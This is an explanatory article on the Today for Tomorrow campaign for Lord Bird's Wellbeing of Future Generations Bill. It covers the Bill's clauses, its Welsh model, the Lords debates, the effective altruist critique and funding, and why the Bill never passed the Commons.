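# Today for Tomorrow: the campaign for Lord Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill

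## What the Bill would have required, and whether it would have worked

The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill would have required public bodies in the United Kingdom to plan for people not yet born. Several versions went before Parliament from 2019 onwards, backed by a campaign called Today for Tomorrow, but none became law. Its sponsor was John Bird, who sits in the House of Lords without a party and was a founder of The Big Issue, the magazine that homeless people sell on British streets. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020) records him telling the Lords in March 2020 that he had spent 25 years helping people in crisis before he realised he should have been preventing those crises.

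Bird's favourite example was the closure of Britain's mental asylums in the 1980s. He thought the asylums horrible, but the government put very little in their place, and he blamed this for many of the ill people he later met sleeping on the streets. By his own account, he and others had warned of it at the time. Nobody in government had a duty to act on such warnings, and the Bill was meant to fill roughly that gap.

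Bird introduced the Bill as a private member's bill, one brought by an individual MP or peer rather than the government. Few of these become law without government help, and their sponsors rarely have access to the government's specialist drafting lawyers. Bird's office did most of the drafting itself, starting from a Welsh law and adding and cutting as it went, which explains some of the untidiness that critics later found.

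### The Welsh model

In the June 2021 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021), Bird called his Bill "nicked" from Wales. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 came into force in April 2016 and at first covered 44 public bodies, including the National Library of Wales. It has seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, and with a thriving culture and Welsh language. Each body must publish objectives that serve these goals and pursue them using five "ways of working": long-term thinking, prevention, integration, collaboration and involvement. A Future Generations Commissioner advises the bodies and reviews what they do. Baroness Andrews, a Labour peer, said in 2020 that the commissioner lacked the powers to do many of the things she wanted.

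### The 2021 version, step by step

The version of May 2021, UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, had 44 clauses and two schedules. It was based on the "future generations principle", under which a body should act to meet the needs of the present without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The wording comes from the 1987 report of a United Nations commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland. The Bill would have bound every body with public functions, including private companies when they did public work. It would have exempted Parliament and matters that belong to the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

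The first step under the Bill was to set national wellbeing goals, which the Welsh Act lists but the Bill did not. A Secretary of State (a senior minister) would have had to hold a public consultation, finish it within nine months of the law coming into force, and lay the recommendations before Parliament. The minister would then have set the goals by regulations, which both Houses had to approve, and consulted the public again every five years. The clause did not oblige the minister to adopt the public's recommendations. The minister would also have had to publish national indicators with dated milestones and report on progress every year.

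The Bill then required each public body to set its own wellbeing objectives, which had to contribute as much as possible to every goal, and to meet them. Government departments had six months to set theirs after each general election or change of prime minister. The Bill kept the five Welsh ways of working and added two more: finding resources for long-term planning, and forecasting emerging risks.

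Clause 11 was the part of the Bill that would have affected ordinary decisions. A body proposing a change in spending, taxation or policy would have had to publish either a "future generations impact assessment", looking at least 25 years ahead, or its reasons for thinking it did not need one. If the assessment found harm to the body's objectives, the body would have had to explain how it would reduce the harm, but not to drop the proposal. Defence and national security were exempt.

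The Bill would also have required each body to sort its planned spending into three kinds: money that stops a problem from arising, money that keeps an existing problem from getting worse, and "acute" money that only deals with the effects. For homelessness (the example is not in the Bill), these might be cheap housing, help with rent arrears, and night shelters. If the preventative share of a body's spending had not risen over the year, it would have had to explain why.

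A Secretary of State would have published a futures and forecasting report within a year of each general election. It would have covered trends and risks over at least the next 25 years, along with each department's plans for them, and every public body would then have had to review its objectives. Bird (2021), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes*, contrasted the report's timescale with that of the government's National Risk Register, which then covered the next two years.

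One existing minister in each department would have had a duty to promote the principle. A joint committee of six MPs and six peers could have examined any bill for its long-term effects and proposed amendments. The head of the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, could have examined how bodies set and pursued their objectives. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, would have reported on the milestones and advised the Treasury on risks to the public finances.

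The main new institution would have been a Future Generations Commission. The prime minister would have appointed its members for seven years, after consulting the devolved leaders and with the approval of both Houses. Bird said the members would be one expert from each country of the United Kingdom and one young person from each devolved country, although the Bill's clauses did not specify this. A citizens' panel of at least 50 people would have advised the Commission.

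The Commission could review a public body and make recommendations. The body had to take "all reasonable steps" to follow them, unless it had good reason not to or decided on another course, in which case it had to publish its reasons. If the Commission suspected a failure, it could investigate and then ask the High Court (in Scotland, the Court of Session) for an order. Private persons could also sue, normally within a year. The court could fine the body, and the fine would go to the Commission.

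This is much more than Wales has, but it is weaker than it looks. A body could decline any recommendation by choosing an alternative and explaining why. Clause 6 imposed a stricter duty on bodies to carry out sustainable development and meet their own objectives, and it did not give them that option. But a body that can be sued for missing objectives it wrote itself has an obvious reason to write easy ones. The requirement to aim for the largest possible contribution discourages this, though it is hard to see how a judge would measure that.

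Bird estimated that the Commission's office would cost about £2 million a year, based on a comparison with the Social Mobility Commission's budget, and that the joint committee would cost £486,000. He gave no figure for the public bodies' staff time, which is probably the largest cost. He wrote that this would depend on whether they could manage with their existing staff.

The long title of the January 2020 version, UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020), provides for a single commissioner and a duty on companies to consider their effect on the country's wellbeing. Medium-sized and large companies would have had to publish reports on this. Baroness Brady, a Conservative peer who otherwise saw merit in the Bill, expected the duty to add paperwork without changing behaviour, and thought pressure from investors and pension savers would do more. Lord Aberdare, who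 had experience of the Welsh Act as a trustee of the National Library of Wales, asked how many bodies would have to comply and urged Bird to start smaller. By 2021 the company duty had gone and a Commission had replaced the commissioner. The July 2022 version, UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, kept the 2021 version's 44 clause headings.

### A road scheme, as an illustration

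Suppose the Department for Transport wants to build a bypass round an English town. Suppose also that the national goals include clean air and regional prosperity, and that the department's own published objectives are to shorten journeys to work and to cut traffic emissions.

The bypass is new public spending, so the department must either assess it over at least 25 years or publish its reasons for not doing so. If the assessment finds quicker journeys but more cars and more carbon, the department must explain how it will reduce the harm, perhaps with a bus lane and some trees, but it may still build the road. In its budget, it must also decide whether the bypass counts as prevention, for example of accidents or of the town's decline. A clever official could make a case for any of the three categories.

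The Commission might now review the department and recommend a railway station instead. The department could decline and publish its reasons. A resident could then argue in the High Court that the department was failing to meet its emissions objective, and a judge would have to decide whether one road counts as a failure. The clauses contain no rule for weighing shorter journeys against carbon emissions. Most of the serious disagreement about the Bill concerns these last few steps.

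### The case against it in the Lords

Lord True, a Cabinet Office minister, answered for the government in both debates. He agreed with the Bill's aims but opposed the means it proposed. In 2020 he called the approach too broad and had misgivings about creating a new public body. In 2021, according to Parallel Parliament, he said government policy was to create such bodies only where there was a pressing need and no viable alternative, and he did not think the Bill met that test. He argued that commissioners with seven-year terms and enforcement powers might entrench one particular view of the future, and he found it hard to see how courts could enforce the duties. He also warned that departments might leave thinking about the future to a powerful commission instead of doing it themselves.

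The last of these is a fair worry about commissions in general, but it doesn't fit this Bill well. The Bill would have made departments set objectives, assess proposals and justify budgets, with a minister in each answerable for those duties.

Lord True also argued that officials already had to weigh long-term value because of the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending. Lord Whitty, a Labour peer, had cited the same book in 2020 as part of the problem. The Green Book discounts future benefits, so a benefit worth *B* that arrives in *t* years counts today as *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 3.5 per cent, which Whitty gave as the current rate, £1,000 of benefit in 25 years counts as about £420. At the earlier rate of 8 per cent, it counted as about £150. Whitty exaggerated when he told the House that a benefit 20 years away shrinks almost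 to nothing, since at 3.5 per cent it keeps about half its value. Still, the effect is large, and the Bill would not have changed the rate. A department could have written an honest 25-year impact assessment and then approved the project using the same discount rate as before.

Lord Moylan, a Conservative, was blunter, calling the Bill bad and anti-democratic because it rested on the idea that voters and their representatives cannot be trusted with the future. He said people had always provided for their descendants, and cited the sewers, the clean air laws and the Victorian railways, which were built by capitalists who needed a century of passengers to get their money back. Lord Lilley added that no Parliament can bind its successors or should try to.

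Bird's explanatory notes had tried to answer the democratic objection in advance. Laws made now will bind people who had no vote on them, and the notes draw on the political theorist Dennis Thompson to argue that voters' concern for their own descendants will not protect those people. That concern weakens for more distant generations, many policies do their worst damage a century or more later, and not every voter has children. Thompson also answers the objection that nobody knows what future people will want. He argues that some of it is easy to guess, such as that they will not want poisoned air or chronic disease.

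That argument seems right, but it leaves open who should speak for future people, even if it shows they have a claim. Lord Moylan's charge looks overstated when applied to the Commission, because an elected minister could refuse its advice and Parliament could repeal the law. The charge has more force against the courts, because a judge could have overruled a minister on a question of policy.

Lord Flight objected instead that big shocks always come as a surprise, and gave Covid as his example. Lord Bourne, also a Conservative, used the pandemic to argue the opposite. He said the government had held a pandemic exercise in October 2016, found that there were too few ventilators, and done nothing. If he is right, the government forecast the problem but didn't follow up. This counts in favour of the Bill's duty on each department to publish plans for the risks in the forecast, and suggests that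 a forecast alone may not do much.

### Enforcement and the record in Wales

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, who had chaired the Commission on Justice in Wales, supported the Bill because its duties could be enforced, the feature that worried the minister. He thought the Welsh Act's duties might be too vague to enforce, and that the Act had no proper mechanism for enforcing them. In his view the Bill would fix both problems, because recommendations from the Commission it would create could make general clauses specific, and the High Court would provide a means of enforcement. He argued that without duties that someone independent can enforce, electoral considerations will always prevail. He did not mention that a body could lawfully choose a different course from the one recommended.

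Peers' reports from Wales in 2020 and 2021 suggest that a weak law can still change habits. Baroness Finlay, who works there, said that public bodies used the Act as a checklist and that it had changed how they thought despite the lack of enforcement. Baroness Wilcox, a former leader of Newport council, described a local board that had turned the Act into a five-year plan covering skills, travel and green spaces. Lord Aberdare said that the National Library had been sceptical at first but then found the exercise useful, with results that were "relatively modest so far". Lord Wigley of Plaid Cymru relayed the view of a member of the Welsh parliament that the Act had helped bring about the 2019 declaration of a climate emergency and had made ministers think harder before spending on roads. The same member thought that limits on powers and money had caused frustration.

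This evidence is thin because it comes largely from people who wanted the Bill to pass, and none of them could show what Wales would have done without its Act. Baroness Finlay also cited minimum alcohol pricing as an example of Welsh concern for the next generation, but Scotland had adopted the same policy without such a law.

Roads are the most concrete case, and the two sides disagree about it. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, welcomed the Welsh government's June 2021 plan to suspend new roadbuilding as a practical demonstration of what such an Act can achieve. Opponents of the Bill pointed to the cancellation of a Welsh road whose forecast benefits were 2.2 times its costs, and called that a loss to future generations. Both may be right that the Welsh Act had an effect, but whether that effect was good depends on one's view of the roads.

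### A dispute among sympathisers

The most detailed criticism came in 2022 from two members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. They wanted governments to think further ahead, but believed the Bill could do serious harm if enacted as drafted.

The critics first objected to the Bill's central principle, because "without compromising" reads like an absolute test. Taken literally, it would forbid a policy that brings a large benefit now but does a tiny harm to later generations, and perhaps also one that leaves those generations slightly worse off in one respect and much better off in others. The critics also thought the definition of preventative spending was so wide that it could cover almost anything, and that departments would relabel their budgets once they had to raise the figure. Judges would have the final say, though they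 have no training in weighing long-term risks and tend to check whether officials followed the right procedure. The critics noted that the courts had declined to intervene under the Welsh Act.

They worried most about construction. Britain already gives objectors many ways to delay a railway or a power line, and vague new duties would add more. Government purchasing would also slow down as officials produced more documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, and in an emergency such as a pandemic, people could die because of the delay. In the bypass example, the department can answer every challenge, but each answer takes time, and a promoter who expects two years of litigation may never propose the road.

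A member of the same movement who had worked on the campaign replied, conceding that the courts' role should be removed, that five separate kinds of oversight were too many and might well obstruct projects, and that there was no compelling evidence that the Bill would work as planned. But the campaigner said it was a campaigning document, which Bird's team had deliberately made a "shopping list" because politicians will support a bill that has their own idea in it. The core was much smaller. It would set long-term goals, give each department intermediate objectives, track progress, and have someone outside party politics keep watch. The campaigner thought none of the criticisms applied to that core. Many of the burdens were also optional, the campaigner argued, since a department could skip an impact assessment by giving its reasons, and if the national goals favoured infrastructure, the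 same machinery would help to get it built.

This is a reasonable defence of the campaign but a weaker one of the text. One critic replied that the contents of a failed draft matter because it can still become the model for one that passes. He also objected to the core idea, arguing that British governments already make long-term plans, often bad ones, such as decades of attempts to steer jobs away from the most productive parts of the country. Telling them to make more, he said, could do damage. The campaigner cited plans that had gone well, in fields including flood defence, sewers and cyber security, and asked whether anyone would want to stop a government that already planned ahead from doing so.

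Two lists of examples cannot settle that question. The critic suggested a better test, imposing the duties first on randomly chosen mayors and comparing them with the rest.

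## Who led and backed the campaign

John Bird founded Today for Tomorrow, and The Big Issue ran it. They had help from a democracy charity, the Welsh commissioner and a group at Cambridge that studies extreme risks. Effective altruists did not lead the campaign, but they argued about the Bill at length, and effective altruist donors paid for some of that help.

### Bird's office and The Big Issue

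Bird found his model in Wales. In his chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), a book of essays from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, he recalled his joy at learning what the Welsh government was doing for future generations. In 2018 he gave the annual Future Generations lecture in Cardiff at the invitation of Sophie Howe, then the Welsh commissioner. By March 2019 he had plans for a UK bill.

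The Big Issue presented the Bill in October 2019 as part of a wider campaign against poverty. The early supporters named in Big Issue's *The Future Generations Bill has been introduced to the House of Lords* are Howe, the Labour peer Lord Adonis, the think tank IPPR, the Intergenerational Foundation (which campaigns for fairness between generations), and Graham Smith of the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development. None of them came from effective altruism or research on extreme risks.

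Alex Phillips managed the campaign. Bird's staff wrote most of the Bill, and in March 2020, without outside help, they organised two open letters from parliamentarians to national newspapers. The Big Issue later decided to set up its own Future Generations Commission, modelled on the one in the Bill, with members from all four nations of the United Kingdom.

### The Foundation and the Welsh commissioner

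The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) worked on the links between democratic government and sustainable development. According to FDSD's *#TODAYFORTOMORROW* (2022), it helped The Big Issue craft the Bill, joined it in launching the campaign in Parliament in February 2020, and sat on the campaign's advisory group. FDSD didn't specify which clauses it had worked on, but it had already proposed a House of Lords committee for future generations, and Smith, who chaired its trustees, had written a report arguing for an office for future generations. The Bill contains proposals similar to both. In 2025 FDSD passed its work to the School of International Futures, which promotes long-term thinking in government.

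Howe could tell British politicians what a future generations commissioner does. Big Issue's *Lord John Bird’s Future Generations Bill is “the start of a movement”* describes her speech at a House of Lords reception in February 2020. She explained how her office had scrutinised motorway extensions, rail franchises and the future of GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. The audience asked her how Bird's Bill would deal with devolution and diversity. She was not neutral, since the Bill would have created a version of her post for the whole country, but the post was then four years old and few other people could speak about it from experience. Gibraltar's commissioner for sustainable development, Daniella Tilbury, also spoke at the reception.

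### CSER and its 2018 paper

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. It declared its support for the campaign in February 2020, in a note above its copy of Geraghty (2020), *Future Generations Bill is “the start of a movement”*. CSER added that the Bill drew on its research and gave one example, a 2018 paper on how Britain might represent future generations.

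That paper, *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O’Brien and Ryan, reprinted in an anthology in 2024), compared institutions in six countries to see which had lasted. Israel's commission, which opened in 2001, could propose bills and in effect veto them. When its first commissioner's five-year term ended, nobody appointed a second. Members of parliament complained that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. Hungary's commissioner, who began in 2008, took up more than 200 substantive environmental cases a year and could call for a halt to damaging activity. Within four years, a new constitution had merged the post with three others and cut its powers and budget. Finland's parliamentary committee for the future, by contrast, has existed since 1993. Its 17 members come from all parties. It has little formal power, but the government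 has tended to adopt its responses to official reports on the future.

Jones and colleagues concluded that politicians are likely to abolish a body strong enough to protect future people, and that any body they will tolerate is probably too weak to do so. Six countries is a small sample, and the Hungarian case is ambiguous because the incoming government was rewriting the whole constitution and might have removed a weaker commissioner too. Jones and colleagues still decided that a small step was better than none, and advised against giving a British institution substantive powers at the start.

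Their seven recommendations were accordingly modest:

- MPs and peers should form an all-party group on future generations.
- The government should have to describe the long-term risks of each of its bills in the explanatory notes.
- Research institutes and think tanks should form an expert panel to advise ministers.
- Any future British Bill of Rights should include the rights of later generations.
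- In the longer term, a joint committee of both Houses should check every government bill for its effect on future generations, as an existing committee does for human rights.
- Any new institution should have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology as well as the environment.
- Civil society should build cross-party support for all this.

They rejected a more dramatic proposal, a third house of Parliament in which randomly chosen citizens could veto new laws, because institutions with vetoes had not survived elsewhere.

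CSER's claim that the Bill drew on this paper is partly fair. The Bill contained a joint committee much like the one the paper proposed, and its impact assessments acted on the concern behind the paper's explanatory notes. But the Bill's main structure came from Wales, and it went against the paper's advice on power: it would have created a Commission that could, in its first year, take a public body to court. Bird's team either weighed the lesson from Israel and Hungary differently or didn't think it mattered in a bill that was unlikely to pass.

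Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of CSER, was the best-known backer from this side. He attended the February 2020 reception and told The Big Issue that the meeting was a very good start, though private members' bills have great difficulty becoming law. He expected the Bill to make people think about long-term issues.

### The all-party group

The paper's first recommendation became the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. An APPG is officially recognised but has no powers or public funding, so the busier ones often rely on charities or companies to pay for staff. The idea came from an earlier version of the paper, which members of two Cambridge student societies wrote in 2017. Two students, Tildy Stokes and the paper's lead author, Natalie Jones, spent that summer looking for contacts in Parliament. They registered the group in October with CSER's support.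 Eighteen parliamentarians joined, including Rees and the Cambridge MP Daniel Zeichner.

The students launched it in Westminster in January 2018. They wanted to combat political short-termism and focus on extreme risks from technology, according to an article they wrote, which CSER republished. Other supporters had different reasons. Intergenerational Foundation's *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* (2018) reports the philosopher Baroness O'Neill's view that the First World War discredited the idea of duty, and that people then came to think mainly about the rights of the living and neglected the unborn.

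Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when a first grant of £28,000 paid for Sam Hilton to work four days a week and Caroline Baylon to work one. Hilton had been a civil servant for five years, working on nuclear safety and financial stability. He had also founded and run Effective Altruism London, according to CSER's *Sam Hilton*. Baylon's background was in defence and think tanks. Natasha Brian joined in spring 2020. CSER hosted the secretariat, and Rees sponsored it in Parliament.

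The politicians leading the group were more varied. The Labour MP Bambos Charalambous was chair and Bird was co-chair. The vice-chairs included the Conservative Simon Fell, the Liberal Democrat Wera Hobhouse and Philippa Whitford of the Scottish National Party. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, counted 108 members by June 2021, including 38 from Labour and 29 Conservatives.

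The group fully endorsed the Bill at its annual meeting in February 2020. Charalambous announced the decision the next month in PoliticsHome's *We must look to the long-term if we are to protect future generations’ interests*, where he acknowledged that his co-chair had started the campaign. The endorsement was not fully independent, because the Bill's sponsor helped to lead the group and its staff had helped with the draft. But it gave Bird a list of sympathetic MPs and peers from every large party, which a peer without a party would otherwise have had to assemble himself.

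The group outlasted the staff who had worked on the Bill. Hilton cut his hours at the start of 2021, when money was short, and Brian resigned in March 2022. Baylon then took over most of the work and moved it towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. In early 2024 a family emergency called her away, there was no money to replace her, and the group lost its registration that March. It registered again and resumed events in November 2025. Hilton gave this account in weeatquince (2025), *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, under the name he uses on an effective altruist forum. He admitted there that effective altruist donors may for a while have been paying for work that didn't closely match their interests.

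### The money from long-termist donors

Long-termists, who think that protecting the long-run future should be a leading moral and political priority, paid for most of the secretariat's work. The first £28,000 came from the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Habryka (2019) lists a further $62,000 for Hilton from the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives away effective altruists' donations. This is probably the "over $60,000" that EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* attributes to Effective Altruism Funds. The same page reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $250,000 by June 2022. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, also recommended the group, partly for its work on existential risk.

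Only some of this went towards the Bill. The secretariat cost about £38,000 in the fifteen months to May 2020 and £63,500 in the next thirteen, and its staff estimated that they spent a quarter of their time on Today for Tomorrow in both periods. If costs are split in proportion to staff time, long-termist donors put roughly £25,000 into the campaign over the 28 months. This figure is rough because staff estimated their time afterwards, and it understates the value of their work because they accepted low pay. Hilton estimated that the secretariat would have cost about £80,000 in the first period if he and Baylon had charged what they could have earned elsewhere.

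All of these grants went to the APPG's secretariat or its staff, not to The Big Issue. The secretariat's accounts do not show how much The Big Issue spent on the campaign or where that money came from, so the long-termists' share of the total cannot be calculated.

### Was it an effective altruist bill?

Two effective altruists who criticised the Bill in 2022 had heard conflicting accounts of effective altruism's role in it. Many people outside the project saw it as an effective altruist bill and thought it reflected on the movement's competence in policy. People closer to the work tended to play down the movement's part and shared many of the critics' concerns. The critics guessed that effective altruists might have drafted or strongly influenced the first version and then become less involved.

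Hilton replied to them. He described himself as the main person from the movement who had worked on the campaign, and said he had some influence but was never in charge. He had an obvious motive to play down his role in 2022, when the Bill was embarrassing some of his friends. His earlier reports are better evidence, because he wrote them partly for the group's donors and so had reason to claim credit. In weeatquince (2020), *APPG on Future Generations impact report*, he claimed only that the APPG had "helped pull together the initial draft", and credited Bird's office with much of the campaign's progress. A year later, Brian and Hilton described Bird and his Big Issue team as the campaign's main leaders.

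The secretariat still played a substantial part, and seems to have continued to do so after the first version, contrary to what the critics supposed. Brian and Hilton reported that the secretariat contributed significantly to the strategy for the 2021 redraft, which aimed to make the Bill more attractive to a Parliament with a large Conservative majority. They met Phillips at least once a week and introduced her to Fell, who then took up the Bill in the Commons. Hilton also worked on the text, and his largest contribution was the section on risks.

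But Hilton preferred short, tightly drafted laws, and Bird's team kept the courts' role and the layers of oversight that Hilton would have cut. An effective altruist in charge would presumably have produced a different Bill. By October 2021, Brian and Hilton were suggesting that the APPG spend less effort on the Bill as it stood and look for smaller changes in the same direction. Unlike Bird, the secretariat could treat the Bill as one project among several.

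The record supports calling effective altruists important helpers in Lord Bird's campaign. Without them, Bird would still have had his Welsh model, his magazine and his seat in the Lords, but the Bill would probably have had a weaker section on risks and he would have had fewer contacts among MPs. Some of the confusion about their role was avoidable. One reader of the 2022 exchange thought the movement should have said early on that the Bill had some effective altruist involvement but was not an effective altruist bill.

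## How the campaign lobbied, and what happened in Parliament

### The pledge and the reception

The Bill was only weeks old when Parliament was dissolved for the December 2019 general election, and Bird had to start again. His campaign asked election candidates to sign a Future Generations Pledge to work on preventing problems such as poverty and the climate crisis, to take account of future generations in policies, budgets and laws, and to back the Bill. The Big Issue's *More than 70 politicians backing our Future Generations Pledge were elected* reports 561 signatories, 72 of whom won seats.

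That was about one MP in nine. The Big Issue later described them as 72 MPs "including all the main party leaders", which isn't quite right. Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn both signed and kept their seats. The Liberal Democrat leader, Jo Swinson, signed but lost her seat, and the Scottish and Welsh nationalist leaders, Nicola Sturgeon and Adam Price, did not sit at Westminster.

Johnson's signature mattered most, but it achieved very little. Three months after he promised to back the Bill, his government told the Lords that it could not support it "as it stands". Candidates risk nothing by signing a pledge like this during an election, and the campaign had no way to punish those who didn't keep it. The pledge did give Bird a number of signatories to quote and a list of people to call.

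The campaign launched in Parliament on 12 February 2020 with a reception in the House of Lords. According to FDSD, which co-hosted the reception, Bird and Howe briefed MPs and peers earlier that day with Graham Smith and the Green MP Caroline Lucas. Big Issue named Lucas, Wera Hobhouse, the Conservative Lord Bourne, Labour's Baroness Lister and the crossbencher Lord Hastings among the guests. Lucas had already agreed to sponsor the Bill in the Commons and Hobhouse was an officer of the APPG, so the reception probably did more to organise supporters than to win over sceptics.

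### Letters, emails and ministers

When the pandemic arrived a month later, the campaign used it to argue for the Bill. In March 2020, the MPs sponsoring the Bill sent an open letter to The Guardian, and in an open letter to the Financial Times, 37 peers backed Bird's reply to an essay by the historian Yuval Harari. The APPG for Future Generations later reported that it had written opinion articles for Bird and the Conservative MP Simon Fell in outlets including the Evening Standard and The Telegraph.

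Lobbying of individual MPs had to move online. In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill will enshrine long-term planning*, Bird and Fell invited MPs to a "Wellbeing Week" in January 2021, when they could book five minutes with young activists who wanted their support. That summer The Big Issue asked readers to email their MPs about a virtual reception on 30 June. These requests were modest, but there was no Commons vote in which the campaign could ask MPs to back the bill.

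Bird also spent a good deal of time with ministers. He told the Lords in June 2021 that the difficulty was persuading a Conservative government to take the future seriously while "never, ever telling them off". Ministers always replied that they already took the future into account. Backbenchers could be harder to persuade. When one new MP from the north of England asked what the Bill would do for a constituent who came to her in desperate trouble, Bird answered, "Nothing", and then asked her what would have happened if her predecessors had dealt with the problem decades earlier. It's a good answer, but an MP with a marginal seat would have nothing to show for supporting the Bill.

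Lord Bird was less polite outside the House. In a 2022 podcast, Hear This Idea's *Lord Bird on the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, he called ministers' claims about long-term planning "absolute crap". Yet he told the Lords in February 2022 that certain unnamed departments were very much in favour of the Bill, though any such support didn't change the government's position.

### The poll

The campaign told Conservatives that planning ahead would win votes. It commissioned research from the consultancy Portland Communications, which did the work in July 2020. Bird launched the resulting report, *Facing the Future* (also called *Facing Our Future*), on 30 June 2021. Simon Fell's *MP joins forces with The Big Issue founder* reports that 69 per cent of the public wanted the government to do more to plan for long-term threats, rising to 73 per cent of swing voters, and that 61 per cent said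 they expected more of this the longer a party had been in power. The Big Issue's *Two-thirds of UK voters want more long-term thinking from politicians* adds that 62 per cent wanted ministers to be more accountable.

The Big Issue reported a sample of 1,500 people, while Morning Star's *Climate crisis* reported 1,000 adults. The difference hardly affects the 69 per cent figure, which would be accurate to within two or three points if the sample was random. The figure for swing voters is less certain. Even if there were 500 of them, the margin of error would be about four points, as large as the gap between their figure and the whole public's.

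A bigger weakness is that people can want more planning without wanting this Bill. The Morning Star presented the result as overwhelming support for a legal duty, but the figure it gave was for planning. Few people will object to preparing for threats when the cost isn't mentioned, especially in the first summer of a pandemic.

Still, the launch was well timed. The Conservatives had just lost the safe seat of Chesham and Amersham, and another by-election was due that week. Fell, who represented Barrow and Furness, said that voters in newly Conservative seats like his were asking for long-term thinking.

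### Something for everyone

Bird's team put many backers' ideas into the Bill so that as many politicians as possible would find their own cause in it. The long title of the first version, UK Parliament's *Well-being of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2019), covered objectives, impact assessments, preventative spending, a commissioner and a joint committee. The long title of the January 2020 version added public contracts and the duty on companies.

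The APPG's staff took the words "as it stands" in the government's refusal to mean that an amended Bill might succeed. The 2021 redraft was meant to please Conservatives, and it eased the burden on business by dropping the provisions on contracts and companies. But it also gave the state much more to do, adding a national consultation, a forecasting report, a duty on the Office for Budget Responsibility and a responsible minister in every department. In the June 2021 debate, Lord Flight counted the Bill's clauses, schedules and parts and asked, "Goodness me—where is all this leading?"

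The tactic worked as a way of collecting supporters. Thirty-six peers spoke in that debate, most in favour, and many raised causes they already cared about. Lord Moynihan wanted more attention to sport and exercise, Lord Blunkett recalled Labour's Sure Start centres for young children, and Lord Watson, for Labour, called for primary schools to teach children how to manage money. By September, Fell could claim the backing of eight parties and more than 100 organisations, as he did in *Why I’m Introducing a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*.

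The drawback was that these people did not all support the same thing. Baroness Watkins liked the principles but thought the consultations could become repetitive and slow policy down. Baroness Garden feared that some measures were too demanding for a private member's bill. Lord McConnell welcomed the bill but was not sure that a law was needed. None of them had to say which parts they would give up. A minister willing to concede something, perhaps the 25-year forecast, had no short bill to accept.

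Sam Hilton wrote in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review* (2025) that more specific requests might have achieved more. He was writing about the group's policy work as a whole, but the Bill is a clear example. Including so many measures in the draft made sense for getting attention, but it was a poor way to persuade a government that disliked the Bill's breadth to make it law.

### Through the Lords

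Supporters introduced the Bill six times in all, counting the two versions that began in the Commons.

| Introduced | House | Sponsor | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2019 | Lords | Lord Bird | First reading |
| 8 January 2020 | Lords | Lord Bird | Second reading, 13 March 2020 |
| 24 March 2020 | Commons | Caroline Lucas | First reading |
| 20 May 2021 | Lords | Lord Bird | Passed the Lords, 4 February 2022; first reading in the Commons |
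| 21 June 2021 | Commons | Simon Fell | First reading |
| 8 July 2022 | Lords | Lord Bird | First reading |

According to The Big Issue, the Green peer Baroness Jones carried out the first reading of the 2019 version, a formality with no debate. Peers draw lots for priority at the start of each session, and Bird came fourth in December 2019, before he introduced the Bill again. This was high enough to secure a second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on 13 March 2020. The pandemic stalled the Bill soon afterwards, and it had gone no further when the session ended in 2021.

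Bird came first in the next ballot. The new version of the bill had its second reading on 25 June 2021. Several speakers left their doubts for the committee stage, when peers can go through a bill clause by clause. Lord Mackay, a Conservative who supported the bill, wanted the whole system examined carefully at that stage. Lord Watson asked whether the government had examined the Welsh model, as it had said in March 2020 that it must. Lord True replied that they would no doubt examine it closely in committee.

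By 10 November nobody had put down an amendment or asked to speak, so Bird moved that the House skip the committee stage, and it agreed. The House passed the Bill without a division on 4 February 2022. Parallel Parliament records three speeches that day, from Bird, Watson and Blunkett, all in favour.

This was the furthest the Bill got, but it is weak evidence that the Lords approved of its contents. Peers had not voted on any of its clauses, and the government had not withdrawn its objections. Peers may have seen little point in amending a bill they expected the Commons to stop. Skipping the committee stage suited Bird because it saved time and kept his text intact, but it also left in the faults his own supporters had pointed out.

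### No debate in the Commons

MPs never held a second-reading debate on any version. The government controls most of the Commons' time, and private members' bills normally get only 13 Fridays in a session. MPs who do well in the Commons ballot have first claim on those days. A bill further down the list will often get no debate, and a single objection is then enough to block it. According to the podcast that interviewed Bird, fewer than 5 per cent of private members' bills had become law over the previous decade.

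Lucas used the ten-minute rule, which lets an MP make a short speech asking for permission to bring in a bill. She spoke on 24 March 2020, the day after Johnson announced the first lockdown. She cited a Scottish study that attributed 40 per cent of public spending to social problems that earlier action could have avoided, and a Joseph Rowntree Foundation estimate that poverty cost Britain £78 billion a year. She also reminded the prime minister of his pledge. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations* (2020) lists 11 co-sponsors who, with Lucas, came from seven parties. Nobody spoke against her, and the House gave permission without a vote.

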